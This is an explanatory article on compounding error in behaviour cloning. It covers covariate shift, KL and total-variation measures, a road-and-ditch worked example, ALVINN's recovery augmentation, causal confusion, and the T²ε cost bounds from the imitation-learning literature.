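# Compounding error in behaviour cloning and the KL divergence between trajectory distributions

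## What does behaviour cloning train a policy to do?

Behaviour cloning is a way of teaching a machine a task by example. An expert, usually a person, does the task several times while a recorder stores each situation and the action the expert took. A supervised learning algorithm then uses these recordings to fit a policy, which is a rule that maps situations to actions. The algorithm learns only from the recordings, without trying out the policy or querying the expert during training.

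Behaviour cloning has a well-known weakness called compounding error. A policy that copies the expert almost perfectly in the recorded situations can still do badly when it acts by itself, because one small mistake can put it in a situation that the recordings do not contain, where further mistakes are more likely. One can measure this by comparing the learner's complete runs with the expert's, commonly using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

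Behaviour cloning suits tasks that are easy to demonstrate but hard to score with a formula. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lists robotics, autonomous driving and text generation as areas that use imitation learning, the wider family to which behaviour cloning belongs, and all three still use it in 2026. In robotics, demonstrations help to train vision-language-action models, which *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes as policies that connect visual and linguistic knowledge to robot actions. Driving is the oldest application of the three. The ALVINN system of 1988 learned to steer a van from a human driver's example. For language models, behaviour cloning is called supervised fine-tuning. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next word or word fragment, and the model learns to continue example answers as their writers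 did.

### States, actions and trajectories

The theory divides a task into steps. At each step the vehicle, robot or program is in a state s and takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). These probabilities are called the environment's dynamics. The state includes everything about the present that affects what happens next, so earlier history makes no difference once the state is known. A single camera image rarely contains all of this information, so designers often give the policy several recent images at once.

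A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each action a in each state s. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. Here π* is the policy of the expert that supplied the demonstrations, and π̂ is the learner's policy. The expert need not be optimal, since the goal is for the learner to do about as well as the expert.

One run of the task lasts T steps, and T is the horizon. The run leaves behind a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on up to step T. Since both the policy and the environment may involve chance, a policy produces some trajectories more often than others. The trajectory distribution P^π collects these probabilities. For any one trajectory the probability is a product,

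P^π(τ) = p(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁,a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × …

in which the factors written p belong to the environment and are the same for every policy. Only the factors written π differ between expert and learner.

To compare policies one needs a cost. The set-up here follows Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J(π) is the expected total over the T steps when π is in control. The difference J(π̂) − J(π*) is the cost gap. The learner may never observe these costs, so Ross and colleagues look for guarantees that hold whatever the cost function happens to be, on the strength of how well the learner mimics the expert. (Other authors maximise rewards instead. If each reward r lies between 0 and 1, setting the cost to 1 − r leaves the gap between two policies unchanged.)

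The state distribution d^π of a policy π is the fraction of steps the policy spends in each state, measured over many runs. The states in the training data come from the expert's state distribution, d^π*.

### The road and the ditch

A small example shows most of the effects. A vehicle is either on the road or in the ditch, and it has two possible actions in each place.

| State | Action | Next state | Cost of this step |
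|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Keep straight | Road | 0 |
| Road | Swerve | Ditch | 0 |
| Ditch | Return | Road | 1 |
| Ditch | Stay | Ditch | 1 |

The vehicle starts on the road. The expert keeps straight at every step, so its total cost is 0 and d^π* assigns probability 1 to the road. The expert would return to the road at once if it were in the ditch, but it never goes there, so the recordings contain no example of this.

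Suppose a learner swerves into the ditch with probability 0.01 at each step on the road, and returns with probability 0.5 at each step in the ditch. Over T = 5 steps, it might keep straight, swerve, stay in the ditch, return and keep straight again. This trajectory spends two steps in the ditch, so its cost is 2. Its probability is 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.99, or about 0.0025. The trajectory in which the learner keeps straight five times has probability 0.99⁵, or about 0.951. Under the expert's policy, that trajectory has probability 1 and every other trajectory has probability 0.

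### Three ways to score a copy

Behaviour cloning, as described in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025), first splits n demonstrations of T steps each into nT state-action pairs and shuffles them. It then adjusts the policy's parameters, one small batch of pairs at a time, to lower the average loss, a number that measures the mismatch between the policy's output and the expert's action. Three losses are common, and they favour slightly different policies.

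The simplest is a count of wrong actions, also known as the 0–1 loss. Each pair scores 0 if the policy picks the expert's action and 1 if it picks any other:

(1/nT) × Σ 1[π(s) ≠ a], summed over all recorded pairs (s, a).

With unlimited data, this average becomes the per-step error ε, the probability that the learner departs from the expert in a state drawn from d^π*. For the learner on the road above, ε is 0.01. Under this loss, a near miss counts as much as a large error. The loss is also hard to minimise by gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, because a tiny change in the parameters usually changes no decision, so the gradient is usually zero.

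Squared error is the usual choice when actions are numbers, such as steering angles. If the policy outputs μ(s) in state s and the expert's action is a, the loss is ‖a − μ(s)‖². An error of one degree gives a loss of 1, and an error of ten degrees gives a loss of 100. In each state, the output that minimises the expected loss is the average of the expert's actions there, which can be a bad action. If the expert passes a tree on the left half the time and on the right the other half, steering at the average angle hits the tree.

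Log loss applies to policies that output probabilities. The loss on a pair is −ln π(a|s), the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The loss grows without limit as the probability goes to zero, so it is largest when the policy gave almost no probability to something the expert did. At the tree, the policy with the lowest log loss goes left half the time and right half the time, as the expert does. Minimising log loss is the same as choosing the policy under which the recorded actions are most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. Up to constants, squared error is the log loss of a policy that is a bell curve of fixed width around μ(s).

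When the expert is deterministic, the average log loss is also an upper bound on the error rate ε. If the learner gives probability p to the expert's action, it chooses a wrong action with probability 1 − p, which is never larger than −ln p. For the learner in the example, the average log loss is 0.01005 and ε is 0.01. The guarantees of Ross and colleagues hold for any loss that is an upper bound on the 0–1 loss, so they apply to log loss.

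Whatever the loss, it is averaged over states that the expert visited. In the example, this average doesn't depend on what the learner does in the ditch. Two policies that behave alike on the road therefore get the same training score, even if one would always return to the road from the ditch and the other would stay in the ditch forever.

### An assumption that acting breaks

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Each is drawn separately from one fixed distribution, and inputs after training come from that distribution too. Low error on fresh examples then predicts low error in use. A program that sorts photographs meets the assumption well enough, because mistaking a cat for a dog does not change which photograph comes next.

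A policy has a hand in its own next input. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, made this the starting point of their analysis: the learned policy influences the future states on which it will be tested, so the training and test data are not i.i.d. If the vehicle swerves now, the next state is the ditch. The difference shows up in one symbol. Write ℓ(s, π) for the loss of policy π in state s. Behaviour cloning looks for the policy that minimises

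the average of ℓ(s, π) over states s from d^π*,

whereas good behaviour in use calls for a small value of

the average of ℓ(s, π) over states s from d^π.

The policy appears twice in the second expression, in the loss and in the distribution of states, so changing the policy to lower the loss also changes the states over which one takes the average. Ross and colleagues point out that this makes the problem non-convex even where the loss itself is convex, so a search can get stuck in a poor solution. One also cannot simply calculate d^π, because the dynamics are generally unknown and complicated. The only way to sample from it is to let the policy act, which behaviour cloning by definition does not do. The difference between the states in training and the states in use is an instance of covariate shift.

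The assumption can also fail when the expert and the learner have different bodies, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) mentions. For example, a robot learning from a person may be unable to carry out the person's movements. This is a real difficulty in robotics, but compounding error can occur without it, as in the example, where the expert and the learner drive the same vehicle.

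Successive states in one demonstration resemble each other, so a demonstration of a thousand steps may hold far less information than a thousand independent examples. Foster and colleagues note that, when error is measured by the count of wrong actions or by squared error, the standard guarantee on the per-step error improves with the number of demonstrations n but, in the worst case, not with their length.

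### Two measures of difference

Comparing how two policies behave means comparing two probability distributions, and two coins give a simple example of how to measure the difference. Let P be the distribution of a fair coin flip, and let Q be the distribution for a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9.

The KL divergence of P from Q is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

with the sum running over all outcomes x. The logarithm is positive for outcomes that are more probable under P and negative for those that are more probable under Q, and the formula averages it over outcomes drawn from P. For the coins this gives

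0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511.

Individual terms can be negative, as the heads term is here, but the total never is, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The total also depends on the order of the distributions. Drawing from the biased coin instead gives KL(Q ‖ P) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368. For an expert and a learner, forward KL puts the expert's distribution first and reverse KL puts the learner's first.

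In any one state, the log loss averaged over the expert's actions equals the forward KL divergence, from the expert's action probabilities to the learner's, plus the entropy of the expert's actions, which training cannot change. A similar relation holds for whole trajectories.

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes:

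TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

The total variation distance between the two coins is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4, which is the difference between their probabilities of heads, 0.5 and 0.9. The distance is the same whichever coin comes first. If a bet on the coin costs between 0 and 1, swapping one coin for the other changes the expected cost by at most 0.4.

If the KL divergence is small, the total variation distance must also be small, because Pinsker's inequality gives TV ≤ √(KL/2). For these coins, the bound computed from KL(P ‖ Q) is 0.51, and the true distance is 0.4. A small total variation distance does not guarantee a small KL divergence, because KL has no upper limit and is infinite if Q assigns zero probability to something that P can produce.

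The two measures also grow differently over a sequence of flips. Two flips have four possible outcomes. Their probabilities are 0.25 each under P, and 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01 under Q. The KL divergence doubles from 0.511 to 1.022, and rises by another 0.511 with each further flip. Total variation distance rises from 0.4 to 0.56, and can never exceed 1.

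## Why does the cloned policy reach states the expert never showed it?

Suppose a policy learns to steer a car along a lane from recordings of a driver who stayed close to the centre. The policy copies the driver imperfectly, so at some step it steers slightly too far left. The car is then a few centimetres left of where the driver would have been, and the camera image looks a little different from most of the recorded ones. Because the policy had fewer similar examples to learn from, it is usually less accurate here and more likely to make another error. That error can take the car to a position that the recordings barely cover, where the error rate is higher still. After enough of these errors, the car is at the edge of the lane, and the policy has no examples of what to do there. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, ran a cloned policy in a driving simulator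 at 20 decisions per second. A one-minute drive at that rate contains 1,200 decisions, and this drift can start at any of them.

Errors compound in this way only if the learner leaves the expert's states and then acts badly outside them. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie treat these as separate challenges in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning (when the action space is continuous)*, and either one alone does little harm. In the road-and-ditch example, the learner's policy for the ditch wouldn't matter if it never swerved. If it swerved now and then but always returned at the next step, each swerve would add only one step of error. Behaviour cloning makes departures rarer by lowering the per-step error, but it doesn't constrain what the learner does after a departure.

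A neural network may still behave sensibly in states the expert never showed it, by generalising from what it has learned. Kieto's policy learned from about 3.3 hours of driving by the simulator's autopilot, with no deliberate examples of recovery. When alone on the road, it drove for hours without a collision, and Kieto saw it recover from large deviations. The training recordings started up to 25 centimetres and 3 degrees off course, which may have helped. Kieto does not claim that the policy recovers systematically.

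### What can follow one mistake

After a cloned policy makes an error, its deviation from the expert's trajectory can shrink, persist or grow, depending on how the policy and environment interact. Similarly, a ball that is pushed rolls back if it is at the bottom of a bowl, stays where the push left it on a flat table, and keeps rolling away from the top of a dome. Simchowitz and colleagues show that in the worst case the policy's deviation grows exponentially.

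The road-and-ditch example can show all three outcomes if the ditch begins one metre from the road and a vehicle in it can also drive farther from the road, at one metre per step. The table compares three learners over T = 100 steps. Each swerves with probability 0.01 at every step on the road, and they differ only in what they do after swerving.

| Behaviour in the ditch | Error rate on held-out expert data | Expected cost over 100 steps | Expected distance from the road at step 100 |
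|---|---|---|---|
| Returns at once | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 m |
| Stays in place | 0.01 | 36.6 | 0.63 m |
| Drives further away | 0.01 | 36.6 | 36.6 m |

The learner that stays in place is in the ditch at step t unless it has kept straight t − 1 times in a row, so the probability that it is in the ditch is 1 − 0.99^(t−1). Summing this over 100 steps gives an expected 36.6 steps in the ditch. The total cost is no higher for a learner that drives away, because the cost per step is at most 1, but an expert who took over at the end would need much longer to bring that learner's vehicle back.

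Held-out data are demonstrations that engineers keep out of training and use for testing. Here every held-out demonstration stays on the road, so the three learners get the same score, whether the test counts errors or uses log loss. A larger test set would measure the 0.01 more precisely but still would not distinguish the learners.

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compared held-out error with success on a real robot arm that picks up an object and puts it down elsewhere. The study scored 82 saved versions of four policies on 25 held-out demonstrations and ran them on the robot 930 times in total. For each policy, lower held-out error went with more success, with rank correlations between −0.23 and −0.88. But the number of training demonstrations predicted success just as well, and among versions trained on the same data from different random starting points, held-out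 error had no relation to success. In the most common failure, the arm never left its rest pose. This happened in 96% of the runs for one policy trained on untrimmed recordings. Demonstrations cannot contain this failure, because the arm always starts moving in them.

### Splitting the learner's loss

An exact equation separates the part of the loss that held-out data can measure from the part they miss. Let L(P) be the learner's expected total loss over T steps, in states that come from the trajectory distribution P. The actions under test are always the learner's, and only the source of the states changes. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, write the loss on the learner's own trajectories as

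L(P^π̂) = L(P^π*) + [ L(P^π̂) − L(P^π*) ].

The equation holds for any policy and any loss, since it only adds and subtracts the same quantity. Behaviour cloning minimises L(P^π*), the loss on the expert's trajectories, which we can estimate from held-out demonstrations. The shift term in brackets is the extra loss from covariate shift. To estimate it directly, we have to let the learner act and know what the expert would have done in the states the learner reached.

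For the learners in the table, the loss is the number of wrong actions. Any action in the ditch other than returning is wrong, because the expert would return. On the expert's trajectories, each learner averages 100 × 0.01 = 1 error. On its own trajectories, the learner that stays in the ditch averages 37.2 errors, so its shift term is 36.2. The learner that returns at once averages 0.99, so its shift term is −0.01. This term is negative because the learner makes no errors during the few steps it spends in the ditch, which lowers its total.

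More demonstrations of the same kind reduce the loss on the expert's trajectories. They also reduce the shift term, because a learner that errs less often leaves the road less often. If the learner that stays in the ditch halved its error rate to 0.005, its expected cost over 100 steps would fall from 36.6 to 21.2. But each swerve would still leave it in the ditch for the rest of the run, because more recordings of a driver who never leaves the road don't show how to get back onto it.

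How much this matters depends on whether training can eliminate the errors. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three regimes. The easy one is the realisable case, in which the learner can represent the expert's policy. With enough data, the learner then matches the expert and stays in the states the expert visits. The paper argues that the standard simulated benchmarks are of this kind. With 25 demonstrations, plain behaviour cloning scored 5,349 on a two-legged walking task where the expert scored 5,496, but only 3,353 on a four-legged one where the expert scored 4,186.

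In the other two regimes, some error remains however much data there is, for instance because the learner's sensors miss something the expert could see. In what Spencer and colleagues call the "Goldilocks" regime, the expert visits every state with at least some small probability, so a large enough set of recordings will include recoveries. They suspect that many real tasks belong to this regime. In the hard regime, the expert never visits some states, and the learner cannot find out from recordings how to leave them. Ross and Bagnell showed that the total cost can then grow with the square of the horizon. A skilled expert can make this worse, because it makes fewer mistakes and so leaves fewer examples of how to correct them.

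### ALVINN and the edge of the road

Dean Pomerleau encountered this problem at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, while building ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted van. In *ALVINN*, he trained the original network on 1,200 computer-generated road images rather than on a human's driving. Each image was paired with the turn that would bring the van to the road's centre seven metres ahead. The images showed the road from many positions and angles, including views from a van that was off course. After this training, the network drove the van along a 400-metre path through woodland at half a metre per second. Pomerleau already hoped to train on real driving, and warned that the network would then also need examples of returning to the centre after a mistake.

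Simulated roads took hours to generate, and a network trained on them could fail on a bend sharper than any in the simulation. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau therefore switched to camera images and steering recorded while a person drove. This caused the problem he had foreseen, because the driver kept to the middle of the road and the training data included no images taken after the van had strayed from it.

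In *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau (1992) explains why he rejected one possible remedy, having the driver swerve on purpose and then steer back. The network would learn to swerve off the road as well as back on, unless someone switched off the learning during each swerve, and swerving in traffic is dangerous. Instead, he altered the camera images to give the network examples of recoveries that nobody had driven. Software made 14 copies of each image, showing the road as it would look from a van up to 0.6 metres to one side and turned by up to 6 degrees. For each copy, the software calculated the steering arc from the van's imagined position to the point that the real van would reach in two or three seconds on the driver's current course.

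Pomerleau tested the idea on 100 metres of cycle path. A network trained only on the original images soon drove off the right-hand side. A network also trained on the altered copies followed the whole path, on average 28.9 centimetres right of centre. A third, which added a buffer of 200 earlier images so that the latest stretch of road did not dominate training, averaged 2.7 centimetres. The test does not isolate the effect of recovery examples, because all three training drives ended in a long right turn, and Pomerleau attributes the first network's failure to learning that turn too well.

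His method needs outside knowledge of how the image changes when the van moves and which steering direction would correct the displacement. He got both from the geometry of flat ground and a simple model of steering. Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, apply a related idea to robots that plan several actions at a time. They alter the recorded position of the robot's own joints and train the policy to rejoin the demonstrated path by the later part of its plan. This made policies more robust on 51 manipulation tasks. Others collect real recoveries. In *InfraVLA* (2026), a supervisor takes over once a navigating robot has left the demonstrated path.

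### Relying on the wrong cue

ALVINN's altered images caused another problem. Moving the viewpoint sideways leaves part of the new image blank, and Pomerleau's first method filled the gap by smearing nearby features across it. The length of the smear happened to correlate with the correct steering direction, so the network learned to steer by it. Real camera images contain no smears, so the network drove poorly. A more realistic way of filling the gap reduced the steering error on real images by 37%.

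A misleading cue can also come from the expert's own actions. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light is on in almost every recorded image in which the driver is braking, so a policy can get a low training loss by braking whenever the light is on and ignoring a pedestrian ahead. On the road, this policy doesn't start braking, because the light comes on only after it brakes. The same network with the dashboard hidden has to respond to the pedestrian, and drives well. De Haan and colleagues call this failure causal misidentification, or causal confusion, because the policy treats an effect of the expert's action as its cause.

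The previous action is a common cue of this kind. Suppose a driver brakes five times in a one-minute drive of 1,200 steps. A policy that always repeats the driver's last action is wrong only at the 10 steps where the driver starts or stops braking, an error rate of 0.8%. If this policy drives by itself and starts out not braking, it never brakes. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. It can arise even when the policy isn't given its past actions, because the policy can infer them from several recent images.

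To test for the effect, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of policies on the same demonstrations of five simple control tasks and video games. One policy in each pair also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the screen. All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. The policies without the previous action approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew. Those that received it needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never did. In Pong, the policy that could see the previous action scored lower when it played, even though its held-out loss was also lower.

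The same pattern appears in driving experiments by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. A policy that received the car's past path predicted held-out actions better than one that did not, but it drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions on average. The collision counts varied widely between runs, so the difference in distance is firmer evidence.

A policy that relies on the brake light can fail in the middle of the lane, on a road that the recordings cover well, because it has never seen a pedestrian close ahead while the light is still off. In plain drift, the policy may use the right features but lack examples for the place it has reached. Hiding the dashboard would help the policy that relies on the brake light, but shifted images like Pomerleau's would not, since the light would be equally misleading in every copy.

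Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal diagnosis. In these experiments the policy can see everything that influences the expert, so there is no hidden common cause, and with unlimited data from all situations behaviour cloning would find the right policy. They attribute the failures to ordinary covariate shift, made worse by feedback. For example, a policy that brakes once by mistake then sees "brake" as its previous action and keeps braking. When they repeated some of the reported failures with better optimisation and different types of model, behaviour cloning gave reasonable results. De Haan and colleagues' finding that some affected policies caught up when given more demonstrations also fits this account.

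The two groups largely agree on the mechanism and differ mostly over the remedy. If Spencer and colleagues are right, sufficiently varied data and a suitable model are enough. De Haan and colleagues instead try to identify the features that the expert responds to. They train one network that can work with any subset of the features, then go beyond behaviour cloning to choose a subset, either by trying out the resulting policies or by querying the expert. On two of the tasks, this identified the true causes within tens of trial runs. *GABRIL* (2025) uses a record of where human demonstrators were looking to guide the policy towards the features that mattered to them.

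## How fast can the cost grow with the length of the task?

Whether a cloned policy errs because its data are thin or because it follows a misleading cue, the damage depends on how much of the task is left. A swerve on the last step of a drive costs almost nothing, while the same swerve at the start can spoil the whole drive. In 2010 Ross and Bagnell turned this into a theorem. Suppose that the expert is deterministic, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the learner's per-step error is ε. Then

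J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

so the cost gap is at most T²ε. If a mistake had no effect beyond the step on which it happened, the gap could not exceed Tε, and a task twice as long would have at most twice the gap. With compounding, doubling the length can multiply the gap by four.

### Following the first mistake

The proof follows the learner up to its first mistake and assumes the highest possible cost from then on. Let ε_t be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert in the state the expert has reached at step t. The per-step error ε is the average of these probabilities over the T steps, so they sum to Tε.

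If the expert and the learner start in the same state and face the same random events, they pass through the same states for as long as they take the same actions. The learner therefore makes its first mistake in a state that the expert has also reached, and the probability that this happens at step t is at most ε_t. It can be lower because some runs that would have gone wrong at step t have already gone wrong. There is no covariate shift up to the first mistake, which is why an error rate measured on the expert's states can be used here.

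By step t, then, the learner has made a mistake with probability at most ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_t. If it has made none, it pays what the expert pays at that step. If it has made one, we can no longer infer anything about its behaviour from ε, so the proof charges it the maximum, which is 1 more than the expert. The expected extra cost at step t is therefore at most ε_1 + … + ε_t. Summing over all the steps gives

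cost gap ≤ T × ε_1 + (T − 1) × ε_2 + … + 1 × ε_T.

Each mistake's probability appears in the sum once for every step from the mistake to the end of the run, which is at most T times. The probabilities add up to Tε, so the total is at most T × Tε = T²ε.

A lemma in *Active Imitation Learning* (Judah, Fern and colleagues, 2014) leads to the same bound by dividing whole trajectories into two groups. In at least a fraction 1 − Tε of the expert's runs, the learner would have chosen the expert's action at every step. If the learner is deterministic too, both policies produce each of these runs with the same probability, so these runs contribute equally to the two policies' expected totals. The remaining runs make up at most a fraction Tε, and the expert's total can be better by at most T in each, which again gives T × Tε. The two factors of T are the number of occasions for a mistake and the number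 of steps that a single mistake can spoil.

The multipliers in the sum also make the timing of errors matter. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the error probabilities add up to 0.1. The sum with multipliers is 10 if all the error probability is on the first step, 5.05 if it is spread evenly over the steps, and 0.1 if it is all on the last step. Held-out error is the same in all three cases because it averages over the steps.

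The T²ε guarantee is hard to use on long tasks. To ensure that a policy incurs no more than one step's worth of extra cost over 1,000 steps, an engineer would need an error rate of one in a million.

### A learner that never returns to the road

The learner that swerves into the ditch and stays there is close to the worst case that the proof allows. To match the proof, we assign the swerve a cost of 1, the same as each step in the ditch, instead of the 0 it had in the earlier table. The total cost is then the number of wrong actions.

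Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, write the expected cost as a sum over the time of the first mistake. To make its first mistake at step t, the learner must get t − 1 steps right and then err, which has probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1). The mistake then costs T − t + 1. Hence

expected cost = Tε + (T−1)ε(1−ε) + (T−2)ε(1−ε)² + … + ε(1−ε)^(T−1).

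For three steps and ε = 0.1, this is 0.3 + 0.18 + 0.081 = 0.561. Adding up the probability of a wrong action at each step, as for the earlier table, gives a shorter formula. At step t that probability is now 1 − (1−ε)^t, because the swerve itself counts. The powers of 1−ε form a geometric series, and their sum over T steps leaves

expected cost = T − (1−ε)(1 − (1−ε)^T)/ε.

The table uses ε = 0.001. The second column is the cost if errors did not compound, because each one affected a single step.

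| Steps (T) | No compounding (Tε) | Never returns | Bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 1,136 | 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,001 | 100,000 |

When the task doubles from 100 to 200 steps, the cost rises by a factor of 3.9, close to the factor of 4 that quadratic growth would give. While Tε is small, the chance of having swerved by step t is close to tε, and these chances add up to about T²ε/2, half the bound. The factor falls to 3.1 between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, and to 2.1 between 10,000 and 20,000.

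Quadratic growth must eventually stop because no run can cost more than T. The bound T²ε exceeds T once T is greater than 1/ε, here 1,000 steps, so Rajaraman and colleagues state the bound as the smaller of T and T²ε. Around that length, the learner can expect to have made about one mistake, and on average 37% of its steps incur a cost. In much longer runs, it drives for 999 steps on average before it swerves and then incurs a cost of 1 at every remaining step, so its total cost is close to T − 999. The cost then grows linearly, but each additional step adds almost 1, compared with 0.001 without compounding.

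The quadratic regime is therefore the one in which a run will probably contain no mistakes. A policy that cannot recover from mistakes has to operate in this regime to be usable. At 20 decisions per second, the rate in Kieto's driving simulator, 1,000 steps take 50 seconds.

### Examples that reach the bound

Kääriäinen found quadratic growth in 2006 in sequence prediction, where a program labels items one after another, such as the letters of a scanned word. The program may use the previous label to help choose the next. That label is always correct during training, but in use it is the program's own guess and may be wrong.

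A game in the lecture notes *Imitation Learning* (Vodrahalli, 2017) shows how errors can spread. In each round, the player sees a picture of a 0 or a 1 and presses button 0 or button 1. In the first round, the correct button is the one in the picture. After that, a 0 means that the correct button is the same as the previous round's correct button, and a 1 means that it is the other one. An expert who has made no mistakes can apply this rule to the last button pressed. A learner that does the same after pressing one wrong button will be wrong in every round, even if it applies the rule correctly, until a second mistake cancels the first. The expert's recordings contain no example of such a correction.

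Suppose the learner misapplies the rule with probability ε in each round, and let q_t be the probability that its button in round t is wrong. This happens if it was right before and slips, or if it was wrong before and does not slip:

q_t = (1 − q_{t−1})ε + q_{t−1}(1 − ε).

Starting from q_0 = 0, the solution is q_t = (1 − (1−2ε)^t)/2. Adding this up over T rounds gives the formula that Ross and colleagues quote from Kääriäinen for the expected number of mistakes:

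T/2 − (1 − (1−2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

With ε = 0.001, this comes to 4.7 mistakes over 100 rounds and 17.7 over 200, almost the same as for the learner in the ditch. On much longer tasks the player makes fewer mistakes than that learner, about 4,750 over 10,000 rounds, because slips cancel earlier slips and a player who has lost track is right half the time.

John Langford discusses the result in a blog post, *What is the right form of modularity in structured prediction?*. The result applies to every method that must predict a label using only the current observation and its own previous prediction. A method that predicts each label from the full set of observations, ignoring its earlier guesses, makes only Tε mistakes on average. Sequence labelling can therefore avoid compounding in a way that driving cannot, because a driving policy that ignores its last steering command must still act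 from wherever that command took the vehicle.

Ross and Bagnell constructed an example of their own, in which the learner's expected cost is

(1 − εT) × J(π*) + T²ε.

This is the cost of a learner that fails completely with probability εT, at cost T, and otherwise does as well as the expert. The road-and-ditch task gives the same formula if every run starts in a driveway, where the learner turns into the ditch with probability εT and stays there, and the learner never errs on the road. The driveway is only one of the T steps, so the average error per step is still ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, one run in ten fails from the start, so the expected cost is 10, which is exactly T²ε. So when T is at most 1/ε, lowering the bound even by a constant factor requires further assumptions about the task or the learner.

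Rajaraman and colleagues object that this example shows little about behaviour cloning as an algorithm, because Ross and Bagnell stipulate a learner that errs at rate ε. When behaviour cloning is actually run on their problem, a single demonstration brings the cost gap to exactly zero. In the driveway version, one recording shows the expert turning onto the road and keeping straight, so a learner that copies the recorded action in each recorded state never ends up in the ditch.

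The theorem still holds despite the objection, but the example proves only that an error rate of ε, by itself, cannot guarantee a gap smaller than T²ε. Whether training on n demonstrations must produce policies this bad is a separate question. Rajaraman and colleagues construct harder problems to show that it sometimes must, and Foster and colleagues have since re-examined the belief that the cost of behaviour cloning must grow quadratically with the length of the task.

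### Experts that act at random

So far the expert has had one correct action in each state. People are less consistent, and two drivers may pass the same tree on different sides. Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, worked on the problem at the same time as Ross and Bagnell and allowed the expert to choose its actions at random. Their learner is deterministic, though it may follow a different rule at each step. They take ε to be an upper limit, at every step, on the probability that the learner's action differs from the one the expert happens to take. Their paper uses rewards. If these lie between 0 and 1 and we convert them into costs, the general result is

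cost gap ≤ 2√ε × T².

When ε is small, √ε is much larger than ε. At ε = 0.0001, the multiplier 2√ε is 0.02, which is 200 times ε. To halve the bound, the learner has to cut its error rate to a quarter.

The square root comes from a threshold δ in the proof, which can be chosen freely. Syed and Schapire call a state good if the expert takes the learner's action there with probability at least 1 − δ. In a bad state, the learner disagrees with the expert more than a fraction δ of the time. Since the overall error is at most ε, bad states can make up at most a fraction ε/δ of the expert's states at any step.

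They then introduce an intermediate policy, which acts like the expert in good states and like the learner in bad ones. The expert and the intermediate policy differ only in bad states, so by the usual count of possible first differences the gap between them is at most (ε/δ)T². The intermediate policy and the learner may differ in any good state, but only with probability δ or less, so the gap between these two is at most δT². Together,

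cost gap ≤ (δ + ε/δ) × T².

The sum ε/δ + δ is smallest when δ = √ε, where each term equals √ε. A smaller δ increases the first term, and a larger δ increases the second. The threshold is unnecessary if the expert is deterministic, because in any state the expert either always takes the learner's action or never does. As Judah and colleagues point out, one of Syed and Schapire's intermediate lemmas then gives T²ε directly.

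For a good expert, Syed and Schapire prove a second bound. Let Δ be the expert's expected cost minus that of the best possible policy. Then

cost gap ≤ 4εT³ + Δ.

The proof keeps the intermediate policy but compares it with the learner differently. With probability at least 1 − δT, the intermediate policy makes the same choices as the learner throughout a run. In the other runs, it cannot do better than the best possible policy. If it is close to that optimum, departing from the learner's choices cannot gain it much, so the learner loses little by never doing so. Choosing δ = 1/(2T) turns the term (ε/δ)T² into 2εT³, which enters the bound twice, once as the gap between the expert and the intermediate policy and once as part of the intermediate policy's distance from the optimum.

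Syed and Schapire concluded that near-optimal experts are easier to imitate, because the gap then shrinks in proportion to ε instead of √ε and the learner needs fewer demonstrations. Rajaraman and colleagues later removed this contrast by proving that the gap is at most T²ε for any expert, random or not. Here ε is the total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the expert's states. For a deterministic learner, that distance is the probability that the expert chooses a different action, which is the error that Syed and Schapire measure. With T = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the bound of Rajaraman and colleagues is 0.01, while Syed and Schapire's bounds are 20 in general and 4 + Δ for a near-optimal expert.

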